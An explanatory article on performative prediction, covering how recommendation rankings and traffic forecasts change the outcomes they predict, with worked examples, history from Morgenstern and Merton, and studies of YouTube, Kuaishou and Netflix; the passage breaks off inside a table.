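# Self-fulfilling and self-negating predictions in recommendation systems and traffic apps

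## Predictions that people and platforms act on

A self-fulfilling prediction becomes more accurate when people or systems act on it, and a self-negating prediction becomes less accurate. For example, a video platform predicts how long a visitor would watch each video and makes the videos with the longest predicted times the easiest to find, which is partly why visitors then watch them for longer. A traffic app predicts that a road will be clear, so drivers turn on to it and the road fills. In both cases, the prediction partly causes the outcome that is later used to grade it.

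Economists and sociologists have argued over such predictions since the 1920s, mostly about business cycles, banks and elections. In machine learning, where programs derive their predictions from past data, researchers did not treat the problem as a separate subject until 2020. They call it performative prediction, meaning prediction that influences the outcome it predicts.

### How the two systems use predictions

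A recommendation system is software that picks which videos a platform offers each visitor. On YouTube, its picks fill much of the homepage, the "Up Next" suggestions shown with a playing video, and the feed of short vertical clips. YouTube says the system learns from over 80 billion "signals" a day. These include watch history, searches, channel subscriptions, likes, dislikes, and surveys in which viewers rate what they watched. The surveys let the system consider satisfaction as well as watch time. Homepage suggestions depend mainly on a person's watch history, and "Up Next" suggestions mainly on the video now playing.

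YouTube's public description does not give the rule that turns these signals into an order, but a simplified platform with a single rule can illustrate the mechanism. For each candidate video, a model uses the platform's records about the viewer and the video to predict the watch time in minutes. The platform sorts the videos from longest to shortest predicted watch time and fills the page from the top. If four candidates have predictions of 9, 6, 4 and 1 minutes and the page has three places, the video predicted at 9 minutes goes first and the one predicted at 1 minute does not appear. The prediction therefore determines each video's exposure, meaning whether and how prominently the platform shows it. The platform then records how many minutes the viewer watches, if any, and engineers train the next version of the model on those records.

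In outline, a traffic app divides the road network into short stretches, estimates from current and past speeds how long a car will need for each, and adds up the times along every plausible route. If the motorway would take 25 minutes and a back road 21, the app lists the back road first and shows the corresponding arrival time. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes what can happen when a concert ends and an accident has partly blocked the main road. A smaller country road looks faster, many drivers see the same advice at once, and the road they take becomes so congested that it is no longer the fastest.

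On the video platform, software acts on the prediction, and the viewer does not need to see it. A traffic app also ranks its routes, but nothing changes on the road until drivers follow the advice. Each extra car then delays the cars behind it, whereas one person's watch time does not directly increase anyone else's.

### Logged data and accuracy scores

Operators of both kinds of system can check their models against logged data, which records what users did while a particular model chose what they saw. Each row in the video platform's log might include the viewer, the video, its place on the page, the predicted minutes and the minutes watched. A traffic app's log might include the route offered, the predicted travel time and the actual travel time. The model's choices determine what is missing from these logs. The video with a prediction of 1 minute never reached the page, so the log has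 no watch time for it. The traffic log also doesn't show how long the back road would have taken if no driver had seen the forecast.

There are several ways to score predictions against outcomes, and they can give conflicting results. Suppose a model predicts that a viewer will watch four videos for 2, 2, 6 and 6 minutes, and the viewer watches them for 1, 3, 5 and 7 minutes.

Absolute error is how far a prediction is from the actual value, in either direction. Every prediction here is off by 1 minute, so the mean absolute error is 1 minute.

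Correlation measures how closely outcomes rise and fall with predictions, on a scale from −1 to 1. Both columns have a mean of 4. The predictions differ from that mean by −2, −2, 2 and 2, and the outcomes by −3, −1, 1 and 3. The products of the paired differences sum to 16. The squared differences sum to 16 for the predictions and 20 for the outcomes, so the correlation is 16 / √(16 × 20), or about 0.89.

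A model is calibrated if, among the cases where it predicts a value v, the mean outcome is v. Suppose a model predicts that a viewer will watch two videos for 2 minutes each and two others for 6 minutes each. The viewer watches the first two for 1 and 3 minutes, which average 2, and the other two for 5 and 7 minutes, which average 6. The model is perfectly calibrated on these videos, although every prediction was off by a minute.

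Two worse models, scored on the same four outcomes, pull the measures apart.

| Predictions (minutes) | Mean absolute error | Correlation | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 6, 6 | 1 | 0.89 | Yes |
| 4, 4, 12, 12 | 4 | 0.89 | No |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 2 | Undefined | Yes |

The second model doubles every prediction of the first. Its errors are four times as large on average and it is not calibrated, but its correlation is unchanged, and a platform that only sorts by the predictions would produce the same page. Likewise, a traffic app that doubled every travel time would recommend the same routes, but its arrival times would be useless. The third model predicts the average for every video. It is calibrated, and its mean error is half that of the second model, but it gives no basis for ranking the videos. Its correlation is undefined because its predictions do not vary.

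All three measures use only the two columns, so a viewer who went looking for a video and watched it for 7 minutes counts the same as one who watched it for 7 minutes because it was first on the page.

### Private and public predictions

The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private from public predictions in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954). A private prediction is one that nobody acts on before the outcome. When people see a prediction or a system uses it, it is public and can change the outcome. For example, a traffic engineer who writes tomorrow's travel time in a notebook and shows it to nobody has made a private prediction. If an app shows the same number to ten thousand drivers, the prediction is public, and the engineer's past accuracy is no longer enough to tell whether it will come true.

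Publishing a prediction is not enough to make it affect the outcome. *Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2023) uses the weather as its example of a forecast without feedback. People use weather forecasts to decide whether to go hiking, how much to irrigate a field or whether to leave before a storm, but none of these decisions directly affects the weather. A weather forecast can therefore be scored as if it were private, however many people read it. But if a storm warning empties a coastal town, a prediction of how many people the storm would injure may turn out far too high, even though the rain falls as forecast. Whether a prediction counts as private or public thus depends on the quantity predicted as well as on the audience. A video platform's predicted watch time may never appear on any screen, but it is public because the ranking software uses it.

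Businesses and governments also act on public predictions. In another of Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu's examples, a marketing department forecasts that sales will miss the target, managers respond with discounts and advertising, and sales rise. Central banks set interest rates based partly on their staff's inflation forecasts, and the rates then affect inflation.

Economists commonly test a forecaster by fitting a straight line to outcomes plotted against forecasts. If the forecaster is well calibrated, the line has a slope of one and passes through the origin, as it does for the first model in the table. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu fitted such lines to the US Federal Reserve staff's year-ahead inflation forecasts, ten years at a time. The slope stayed near one from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, dropped temporarily, and was near one again at the end of the 1990s. By the mid-2000s it was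 clearly negative, and later it was indistinguishable from zero.

Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu show that such a result need not mean, as is usually assumed, that the forecasters were irrational or minded errors in one direction more than in the other. In their model, the forecaster cannot be sure how strongly the policymaker will react, and a forecast further from zero provokes a larger and less predictable reaction. The forecaster therefore minimizes expected squared error by shading the forecast towards zero, which spoils its calibration. They offer this as one mechanism consistent with the Federal Reserve's record and do not claim that it is the whole explanation. Their model shows that a competent forecaster whose predictions are public can fail a test designed for private predictions.

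### From Morgenstern to machine learning

Doubt about public forecasts goes back at least to 1928, when the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a book on economic forecasting that he had written during a stay at Harvard. According to Friedman's *Fortune Tellers* (2014), Morgenstern thought the economy was too complex to have the regular patterns that Harvard's forecasters hoped to find. He also argued that, even with better data, any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure." He compared the forecaster to Sherlock Holmes pursuing Professor Moriarty, with each man endlessly trying to guess what the other will do, knowing that the other is guessing too. Morgenstern thought the problem got worse with more than two people. He returned to the example in his 1944 book with the mathematician John von Neumann, a founding work of game theory.

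Morgenstern had in mind forecasts that defeat themselves. Twenty years later, the American sociologist Robert K. Merton described and named the opposite case in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). His example is an imaginary bank in 1932 that is sound until a rumour of insolvency spreads. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms more depositors, and the bank fails. Merton defined the self-fulfilling prophecy as a false account of a situation that leads to behaviour which makes it true. The term now also covers predictions that were reasonable from the start. He also saw that such predictions are hard to score, since the prophet "will cite the actual course of events as proof that he was right." He called the reverse case the "suicidal prophecy" and discussed it only in a footnote.

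Merton held that predictions affect their own outcomes only in human affairs; predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, argues instead that the effect requires agents who act on their beliefs, and that these agents only happen to be human. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, separates people who do what they expect others to do from people who do the opposite. His example of the first pattern is the bank run, which Merton also used, because a depositor who expects others to withdraw has reason to withdraw too. His example of the second is the traffic jam, because a driver who expects others on a road has reason to avoid it. He adds that this complicates testing, since people's reactions to a prediction may confirm a false one or falsify a correct one.

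In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered Morgenstern by proving that a public prediction can in principle still come true if the outcome varies continuously with the prediction. Their work influenced economics but had little effect on machine learning, whose standard theory assumed that the choice of model does not affect how the data are generated. Juan Perdomo and colleagues dropped that assumption in the 2020 paper that founded the study of performative prediction. The name comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is one that performs an action, such as "I promise".

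*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, opens with Morgenstern and then discusses two modern cases: content recommendations, which can be self-fulfilling, and traffic predictions, which can be self-negating. It also contrasts Morgenstern's concern, a single authoritative forecast of the whole economy, with machine-learning systems, which make a separate prediction for each person or case. Each prediction can change what that person does, and the changes add up across the population. Recommendations fit this description closely. Traffic predictions fall between the two kinds of forecast, because each driver asks about a separate trip but thousands of the answers may rely on the same estimate for the same stretch of road.

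## What makes a prediction self-fulfilling or self-negating

Determining whether a prediction affected its own outcome requires comparing what happened when people or systems acted on it with what would have happened if they had not. The second outcome is the baseline, N. A prediction p is self-fulfilling if acting on it moves the outcome from N in the direction of p, and self-negating if it moves the outcome in the opposite direction. If the outcome stays at N, the prediction is neither, even if it is accurate.

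Suppose a viewer would watch a video for 5 minutes in an ordinary slot. The model predicts 9 minutes, so the platform puts the video first, and the viewer watches for 7. The outcome moved from 5 towards 9, so the prediction is self-fulfilling, and its error is 2 minutes instead of 4. Now suppose a road would take 30 minutes if no driver saw a forecast. An app predicts 20 minutes, so drivers switch to the road, and the trip takes 38. The outcome moved away from 20, so the prediction is self-negating, and its error is 18 minutes instead of 10.

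### Choosing the baseline and the outcome

We can observe what happens with a prediction or without it, but not both, so somebody has to decide what the other outcome would have been. The philosopher Roger Buck held that calling a prediction "reflexive", meaning that it affects its own outcome, depends on an unstated distinction between normal and disturbed conditions. *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper “Reflexive Predictions”* endorses his view. On a video platform, "normal" could mean that the video gets an average place on the page or that it is hidden. Putting the video first added 2 minutes of viewing compared with an average place, and 7 minutes compared with hiding it. The examples below use an average place as the baseline for videos and a road whose drivers see no forecast as the baseline for traffic.

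Whether a prediction is self-fulfilling or self-negating also depends on which outcome is measured. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* discusses software that predicts where crime will be high. Police send extra patrols to those places and record more crime there, so a prediction about recorded crime can come true even if nobody in the area behaves differently. But if the patrols drive offenders away and crime is measured independently of the police, the same prediction is self-negating. Similarly, according to Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, seeing a personalised prediction can distort the rating a user gives after trying an item. The prediction then changes the reported rating, whether or not it changes how much the user enjoyed the item.

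The article on self-fulfilling prophecies also uses a broader definition, which requires only that the outcome came about because of how somebody used the prediction. Suppose a viewer clicks on a recommended video and watches it for the predicted 9 minutes, but would have searched for it and watched just as long without the recommendation. The article would call this an "operative" self-fulfilling prophecy, because the recommendation brought about the viewing. It reserves "transformative" for cases where the outcome would not have happened otherwise. The comparison with N counts only a change in the outcome, which is zero minutes in this example, so it suits a platform that wants to know how much viewing time its recommendations add.

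### The response function

To know what a different prediction would have done, one needs a rule that covers all of them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call it the response function, R. It gives the outcome R(p) that follows when people or systems act on the prediction p. The simplest version is a straight line:

R(p) = a + bp

If the prediction and the outcome are both in minutes, a is the outcome that would follow a prediction of zero, and the slope, b, is the change in the outcome for each extra minute predicted. Raising the prediction by 10 minutes lengthens the outcome by 8 minutes if b = 0.8, shortens it by 8 minutes if b = −0.8, and has no effect if b = 0.

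Writing the outcome as a function of p alone assumes that two models that give the same number will cause the same outcome. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) states this assumption explicitly, saying that the prediction directly causes part of the outcome and that the model affects the outcome only through the prediction. On a real page this is an approximation, because a video's position also depends on the predictions for competing videos. The straight line is also an approximation, and it can hold only over a limited range because watch time can't be negative.

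A fixed point, p*, is a prediction that is correct once people or systems have acted on it, so p* = a + bp*. Solving for p* gives p* = a/(1 − b), provided that b is not 1. The road in the example above could have the response R(p) = 54 − 0.8p. Its fixed point is 54/1.8 = 30 minutes, and a forecast of 20 minutes leads to a trip of 54 − 16 = 38 minutes.

On that road, the fixed point equals the baseline. Whenever the two are equal, a = (1 − b)N, and the response function becomes R(p) = N + b(p − N). A positive b moves the outcome towards the prediction and a negative b moves it away, so classifying a prediction by the sign of b gives the same result as the definition.

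### The error that an operator sees

An operator who compares predictions with outcomes sees R(p) − p. Substituting the straight line for R(p) gives:

R(p) − p = a + bp − p

Collecting the terms in p gives:

R(p) − p = a − (1 − b)p

Since a = (1 − b)p*, this becomes:

R(p) − p = (1 − b)p* − (1 − b)p

Taking out the common factor leaves:

R(p) − p = (1 − b)(p* − p)

The observed error is thus the distance from the prediction to the fixed point, multiplied by 1 − b. The table shows a prediction of 20 minutes under four responses that all have a fixed point of 30 minutes.

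| Slope b | Response R(p) | Outcome after predicting 20 | Observed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.3 + 0.99p | 20.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 6 + 0.8p | 22 | 2 |
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| −0.8 | 54 − 0.8p | 38 | 18 |

The prediction is 10 minutes from the fixed point in every row, but the error is nine times as large at b = −0.8 as at b = 0.8. An operator who does not know b therefore cannot tell from a 2-minute error how far the prediction is from the fixed point.

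As b approaches 1 with the fixed point held in place, the error of every prediction shrinks towards zero. When b is exactly 1, the formula for p* divides by zero. The error is then a for every prediction, so every prediction comes true if a = 0, and none does otherwise. If a stays at 6 instead while b rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and then 0.95, the fixed point moves from 30 minutes to 60 and then 120, and the error of a 20-minute prediction grows from 2 minutes to 4 and then 5.

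Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009), in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, tested both kinds of slope in a laboratory. Under the rules given in *Market Psychology, Animal Spirits and Reflexivity* (Hommes, 2013), participants forecast a price, and the experimenters calculated the actual price from the average of six forecasts, plus a little random noise. The fixed point was 60 in both versions, with a slope of 20/21 in one and −20/21 in the other. With the negative slope, the forecasts converged on 60 after about ten rounds. With the positive slope, they converged on about 30 within two or three rounds. By the formula, an average forecast of 30 produces a price of about 31.4 under the positive slope, so a forecast at half the fixed point was off by only 1.4. Under the negative slope, the same forecast would have produced a price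 of about 88.6.

Errors are much easier to see when a positive slope is well below 1. In the number guessing game, players choose numbers, usually between 0 and 100, and the player closest to a fraction of the average, typically two thirds, wins. This is a linear response with b = 2/3 and a fixed point of 0, and groups typically get close to 0 within four or five rounds. *Positive expectations feedback experiments and number guessing games* (Sonnemans and Tuinstra, 2008) used new experiments to test why price forecasters were so much slower, and concluded that the strength of the feedback was essential. With a slope of 2/3, the error is a third of the distance to the fixed point, compared with less than a twentieth for a slope of 20/21.

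### Hard cases

Suppose a model correctly predicts that a viewer would watch a video for 4 minutes in an ordinary slot. The platform promotes the video because of this prediction, and the viewer watches for 6 minutes. Since the prediction already equalled the baseline, the outcome could not move towards it, and any influence would make it wrong. The definition therefore can't show the direction of the influence, but the slope of the response can. If a prediction of p minutes leads to R(p) = 4 + 0.5p minutes of viewing, a prediction of 2 would have led to 5 minutes, and a prediction of 8 to 8 minutes. Higher predictions lead to longer viewing, so the platform's use of its predictions is self-fulfilling in general, although this prediction became less accurate.

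Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues prove a related result for medicine in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023). In their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has not changed patients' outcomes, and is therefore useless for choosing treatments.

A log can show the same pattern for a predicted jam that empties the road as for the promoted video, with the prediction right when it has no influence and wrong when it does. Suppose a road would take 40 minutes to drive after a concert and the app predicts 40. Enough drivers avoid the road that the trip takes 22. A higher forecast keeps more drivers away and shortens the trip, so the slope is negative and the effect is self-negating. The warning also helped the drivers who stayed on the road, but it counts as an 18-minute error in an accuracy score.

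A large positive slope can reinforce a prediction and still make it less accurate. For example, suppose a viewer would watch for 4 minutes, the prediction is 6, and the response's fixed point is also 4. With a slope of 1.5, the viewer watches for 4 + 1.5 × 2 = 7 minutes. The outcome overshoots the prediction, but the error falls from 2 minutes to 1. With a slope of 2, the viewer watches for 8 minutes and the error is back to 2. With a slope of 2.5, the viewer watches for 9 minutes and the error rises to 3. In the formula, 1 − b has an absolute value above 1 when b is negative or greater than 2.

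A platform may never show a video that has a very low predicted watch time. Suppose the model predicts 1 minute for a video that the viewer would have watched for 5. If the platform counts the hidden video as 0 minutes of viewing, the outcome has dropped from 5 minutes to below the prediction, and the error appears to be 1 minute instead of 4. But if the model was predicting how long the viewer would watch the video if it were shown, the platform has no outcome to check the prediction against. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes the same gap in lending, where a bank that uses a model to choose its borrowers collects repayment data only on the loans it approved.

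Recommendation systems can also negate their own predictions. If an app predicts which restaurants will be quiet and sends everyone who wants a quiet dinner to the same one, the restaurant fills up and becomes noisy. Recommending lively bars has the opposite effect, because each new customer makes the bar livelier. For recommendations like these, the sign of b depends on whether users compete for what the system recommends, as drivers do for road space and diners do for quiet, but viewers of a video do not.

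Predictions can also be self-fulfilling in some markets and self-negating in others. Hommes explains that investors who expect a share price to rise buy more shares, which pushes the price up, whereas pig farmers who expect a high price raise more pigs, which makes the price fall.

A negative slope can also arise without competition, when someone acts to prevent the predicted outcome. In one of Fybish and Susnjak's examples, a hospital predicts that a patient is likely to be readmitted and prevents the readmission by arranging follow-up care.

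### Direction, accuracy and other uses of the terms

The direction in which a prediction pushes its outcome and its effect on accuracy are therefore separate questions. They usually have matching answers, as in the first two examples above, but the promoted 4-minute video and the slopes above 2 show that they need not. Henshel (1993) made the question of accuracy the title of a paper, *Do self-fulfilling prophecies improve or degrade predictive accuracy?*

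Published definitions do not always separate self-fulfilling from self-negating predictions. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, complained that writers applied the term "reflexive prediction" to distinct phenomena, and usage still varies. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a prediction self-fulfilling if it is a fixed point, meaning that it matches the outcome it leads to. By that definition, a traffic forecast that comes true after drivers have seen it is self-fulfilling, even on a road where forecasting more traffic leads to less. Their example is a newspaper whose AI predicts the probability of a bank run. The example has three fixed points, at forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%. A forecast of 30% would lead to a probability of about 25%, so it would be wrong but close.

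*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) defines self-fulfilling and self-defeating feedback loops by frequency. A loop is self-fulfilling if a certain prediction makes similar cases more common in later data, and self-defeating if it makes them rarer. This definition concerns which cases appear in the model's data, whereas R(p) concerns what happens in a given case.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after doctors start to use it. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen person who has the outcome above a randomly chosen person who does not.

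Their main hypothetical example is a hospital that has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, then gives radiotherapy only to patients with slow-growing tumours, who are predicted to live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds treatment from the patients who would have benefited, and they die sooner. The gap in survival between the two groups widens, so the model still separates them well. In the reverse case, a hospital that treated nobody starts to treat the patients at highest risk, and the treatment works. Their outcomes improve, so the model separates patients less well and its AUC falls. A change in AUC therefore doesn't show whether the predictions would have been right without the intervention,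 or whether the intervention helped.

### Seasonal change, correlation and gaming

Outcomes also change for reasons unrelated to predictions. If a trip takes 22 minutes after a forecast of 40, drivers may have avoided the road because of the forecast, or schools may have been closed and the trip would have taken 22 minutes anyway. Fybish and Susnjak call shifts that a model causes internal, or endogenous, and other shifts external, or exogenous. The theory of performative prediction isolates endogenous shifts. In the basic framework that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, the distribution of the data depends only on which model is in use, so deploying the same model again produces the same distribution. Shifts caused by seasons, new roads and changing tastes need separate treatment.

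Correlation between predictions and outcomes is not evidence of influence either. Suppose one viewer loves chess and another does not, and a model perfectly predicts how long each will watch a chess video, but no software uses the predictions. A line through outcomes plotted against predictions then has a slope of one, but the slope b of the response function is zero. The line compares different viewers with different predictions, whereas b measures how the same viewer's watch time would change if the prediction changed.

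*Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* recounts the Oak School experiment, which Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson described in 1968. The researchers gave every child in an elementary school an intelligence test, chose about a fifth of them at random, and told the teachers that these children's scores promised remarkable gains. Eight months later, the chosen children had gained significantly more IQ points than the rest. Because the selection was random, the predictions contained no information about the children that could explain the correlation. The proposed explanation was that the teachers' expectations changed how they treated the chosen children.

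Gaming is a different process, in which people who know how a system scores them change what it measures to get a better score. Researchers call this strategic classification. In an example from Fybish and Susnjak, a patient who knows that the hospital gives extra care to high-risk cases exaggerates their symptoms at the discharge interview. A video maker might learn that a platform's model predicts longer watch times for certain thumbnails and swap the picture, raising the prediction from 4 minutes to 7. If viewers in an ordinary slot would still watch for 4 minutes, the change has affected only the prediction. A self-fulfilling effect can follow if the platform then promotes the video because of the higher prediction and people watch it for longer.

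Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that performative prediction can also include adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input as little as possible to get a different result. An engineer still needs to know which process is at work. Making the model harder to fool would stop the video maker's trick, but it would not change the extra time people spend watching a video because it is first on the page.

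## How a predicted watch time raises the actual watch time

A platform can use a high predicted watch time to show a video more prominently, so that more people start watching it. Platforms can also display a prediction, such as an expected star rating, which can influence how viewers judge the video. Viewers don't normally see predicted watch times, so these affect viewing through the video's placement.

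### One video, from prediction to training record

Suppose a platform is deciding whether to show a 20-minute video on baking bread to a viewer who often watches cooking programmes. In an average place on the page, the viewer would have a 25% chance of starting the video and would then watch for 12 minutes on average. The expected watch time is therefore 0.25 × 12 = 3 minutes, but the platform's model predicts 5 minutes.

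The platform uses the prediction as the video's ranking score. No other candidate scores above 4.5, so the bread video goes first. The first place attracts more attention than an average one, so the chance that the viewer starts the video rises to 40%. A viewer who starts it still watches for 12 minutes on average, so the expected watch time is now 0.40 × 12 = 4.8 minutes. The prediction was 2 minutes too high for an average place, but it is only 0.2 minutes too high for the first.

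A low prediction has the reverse effect on a video about sharpening knives. In an average position on the page, the viewer would have a 30% chance of starting the video and would watch for 12 minutes if they did, so the expected watch time would be 3.6 minutes. The model predicts only 2 minutes, so the platform puts the video near the bottom of the page, where the chance of starting it falls to 18% and the expected watch time to 2.16 minutes.

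| Video | Minutes in an average place | Predicted minutes | Place | Minutes in that place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking bread | 3 | 5 | First | 4.8 |
| Sharpening knives | 3.6 | 2 | Near the bottom | 2.16 |

Both results go into the log that engineers use to train the next model. Unless the engineers correct for each video's position, the new model will predict about 4.8 minutes for the bread video and 2.16 for the knife video. The bread video will stay on top, although the viewer would watch the knife video longer if both had the same position.

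In a short-video feed, the app plays the top-ranked clip without waiting for a click, and the viewer only decides when to swipe away. A viewer who swipes after 4 seconds still adds 4 seconds to the clip's watch time, even if they would never have picked it from a list.

### How platforms predict watch time

YouTube added watch time to its recommendation system in 2012, after finding that a click did not mean someone had actually watched the video. It gives the example of a tennis fan who looks for Wimbledon highlights, opens several promising videos, and finds people in their bedrooms talking about the match. Views fell by 20% as soon as the change took effect.

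*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes a system in which one neural network picks candidates from the whole catalogue and another ranks them. The goal was to maximise expected watch time per impression (one showing of a video to one person), according to *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)* (hardikp, 2017). Ranking by the probability of a click would have favoured deceptive videos that people don't finish.

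YouTube predicted expected watch time with weighted logistic regression, as acolyer (2016) explains in *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations*. Ordinary logistic regression can estimate the odds of a click, which are the number of impressions with a click divided by the number without. The weighted version weights each click by the time watched. If 1,000 impressions lead to 20 clicks and each of those viewers watches for 5 minutes, the weighted odds are 20 × 5 / 980, or about 0.102. The true average is 100 / 1,000, or 0.1 minutes per impression, so the odds estimate watch time well when clicks are rare.

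This shortcut fails on apps that play videos automatically, as Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *SWaT*, a paper from Meta AI. Suppose 900 of 1,000 impressions count as views, and each view lasts half a minute on average. The true average is 0.45 minutes per impression, but the weighted odds are 450/100 = 4.5, ten times too high.

Yang and colleagues instead divide the playing time into stretches and estimate how likely the viewer is to watch during each one. One version of their model assumes that the viewer skips around and that each second within a stretch has the same chance of being watched. If the stretches last 5, 7 and 10 seconds and the chances are 80%, 50% and 20%, the predicted watch time is 4 + 3.5 + 2 = 9.5 seconds. Another version assumes that the viewer watches in order and decides each second whether to stop.

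Platforms test models that predict watch time by using them for some users and comparing watch times. In *Explicit Uncertainty Modeling for Video Watch Time Prediction* (2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues added an estimate of the model's confidence to the system that predicts watch time at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. Watch time rose by 0.31% in a live test. This shows that changing the prediction model can change how long people watch, but it doesn't show how much of the increase came from finding videos people liked better and how much came from showing the same videos more prominently.

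### What watch time measures

Watch time is an imperfect measure of interest, mainly because long videos collect more of it. A viewer who gives up on a lecture after 2 minutes adds four times as much watch time as one who enjoys a 30-second clip to the end. *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation*, by Liu, Han and colleagues at ByteDance (2025), warns that platforms can end up recommending too many long videos as a result. According to the paper, a video's popularity and a viewer's habits also distort watch time.

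An obvious correction, dividing watch time by the length of the video, gives the same top score to every video that a viewer finishes. But in *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues found that among videos people finished on two Chinese platforms, the longer ones received a higher proportion of likes and shares.

Their explanation is that the end of a video cuts off viewers who would have kept watching. If w is the time a viewer would spend on a video of unlimited length and d is the actual length, the log records the smaller of w and d. Suppose one viewer would stop after 30 seconds and another after 90. The log shows 30 seconds for both if the clip lasts 30 seconds, but 30 and 90 if it lasts 2 minutes.

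Liu and colleagues compare each watch time with those of other people who saw the same video. A viewer who watched for 40 seconds gets a score of 0.8 if 80% of the audience watched for no longer than that. They also compare it with the same person's watch times on other videos of similar length. On a public dataset, a model that combined the two scores had a mean absolute error about 16% lower than that of a standard model that predicted watch time directly.

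Comparing a video's viewers with each other cancels out the advantage of being placed first if the platform puts the video first for everyone. But if the platform puts it first only for people with high predicted watch times, those people may watch it for longer partly because of its position, and their higher scores in the comparison will look like stronger interest.

Some recorded minutes don't reflect any interest in the video. Wu and colleagues mention devices left playing unattended, as well as malfunctions and delays in the data. Because people may also regret what they did watch, YouTube surveys viewers and counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if they give the video four or five stars out of five. Most viewers don't answer, so another model predicts what they would have said. The extra minutes a video gains from better placement may thus be a poor measure of whether viewers were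 glad to have watched it.

### How much placement changes viewing

Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues note in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (2022) that people click mostly on the top few internet search results. These clicks alone do not measure the effect of placement, because search engines are designed to put the best results first, and people might have chosen those results anyway.

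Better evidence comes from cases where a platform changes how prominently it shows existing videos. In 2019, YouTube started to demote what it calls borderline content, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules but do not. YouTube says that in the United States this cut the watch time these videos got from recommendations to non-subscribers by 70%. The videos were still available, so the figure suggests that much of this viewing had depended on exposure. But the figure excludes viewing by people who found the videos through search, and YouTube does not describe a randomised comparison.

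*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate, using data on about two million American Netflix users and the roughly 7,000 films and series available to them. The data cover 35 days in February and March 2025. The outcome is whether a user watched a title for at least a set number of minutes on a given day, so the study mainly measures whether people decide to watch, rather than how long they watch.

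#### The choice model

In the model, each user chooses one title a day or watches nothing on Netflix. If somebody watched several titles, the researchers picked one of them at random. The probability that a user chooses title j is

P(j) = exp(vⱼ + βⱼ) / (1 + Σ exp(vₖ + βₖ))

Here vⱼ is how much the title appeals to the user, which the model estimates from everything the user has watched. The bonus βⱼ is the extra appeal a title gains from being recommended. It depends on where the title appears on the homepage, such as in the large banner at the top or among the first 25 titles, and is zero if Netflix does not recommend it. The sum runs over all titles, and the 1 stands for watching nothing.

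Suppose a documentary's term is 0.01 and the terms for all other titles add up to 1. The user's chance of watching the documentary is 0.01/2.01, or about 0.5%. A bonus that triples the term to 0.03 raises the chance to 0.03/2.03, or about 1.5%. For a user who likes documentaries, the term might be 0.1. The same bonus raises that user's chance from 4.8% to 13%, an increase of about 8 percentage points, compared with about 1 for the first user.

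To estimate the bonuses, the researchers had to separate the effect of a recommendation from the user's taste that led Netflix to make it. Netflix's system shows some titles partly by chance to learn about them. The researchers therefore assumed that, among users and titles with the same recorded characteristics, differences in exposure were as good as random. This assumption would fail if Netflix's system used information about users' tastes that the researchers' model left out. The researchers would then attribute to the recommendation some viewing that would have happened anyway. They report similar bonuses using data from a randomised experiment.

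#### The randomised check

In that experiment, Netflix randomly assigned users to eight groups of about a million each, plus a control group. For five weeks, each of the eight groups saw more titles from one category, such as series or unscripted shows, in place of randomly chosen titles from outside it.

The researchers then measured where the lost viewing went. If the titles that Netflix showed less often fell from 20% to 18% of choices, and one other title rose from 1% to 1.2%, that title gained 0.2 of the 2 percentage points lost, so its diversion ratio is 0.2/2 = 0.1. They fitted their model to the control group alone, used it to predict the ratios in the other groups, and compared its predictions with the measured ratios. The correlation was 0.86, and the model accounted for 73% of the variation.

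This is good evidence that the model can predict how viewers respond when Netflix moves titles around. But the changes in exposure were about as large as those in Netflix's routine experiments, so it is weaker evidence that the model can predict what would happen if the company replaced its whole recommendation system.

#### Selection, exposure and targeting

For each title, Zielnicki and colleagues took the chance that a user to whom Netflix recommends it will watch it, and subtracted the chance that an average user would watch it without a recommendation. They divided this difference into three parts, weighting titles by how often Netflix recommends them.

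Selection accounts for 51.3%, the part that would exist without any recommendation because Netflix picks users who are already more likely to watch the title. Exposure, the increase from recommending the title to an average user, accounts for 6.8%. Targeting, the additional increase because the users Netflix picks respond more strongly than average users do, accounts for the remaining 41.9%.

The study also found that exposure triples an average user's chance of watching a title. This is compatible with a share of only 6.8% because that chance is very low to begin with. Suppose it is 1 in 1,000 per day and a recommendation triples it. The study's percentages then imply roughly the following.

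| User | Chance without a recommendation | Chance with a recommendation |
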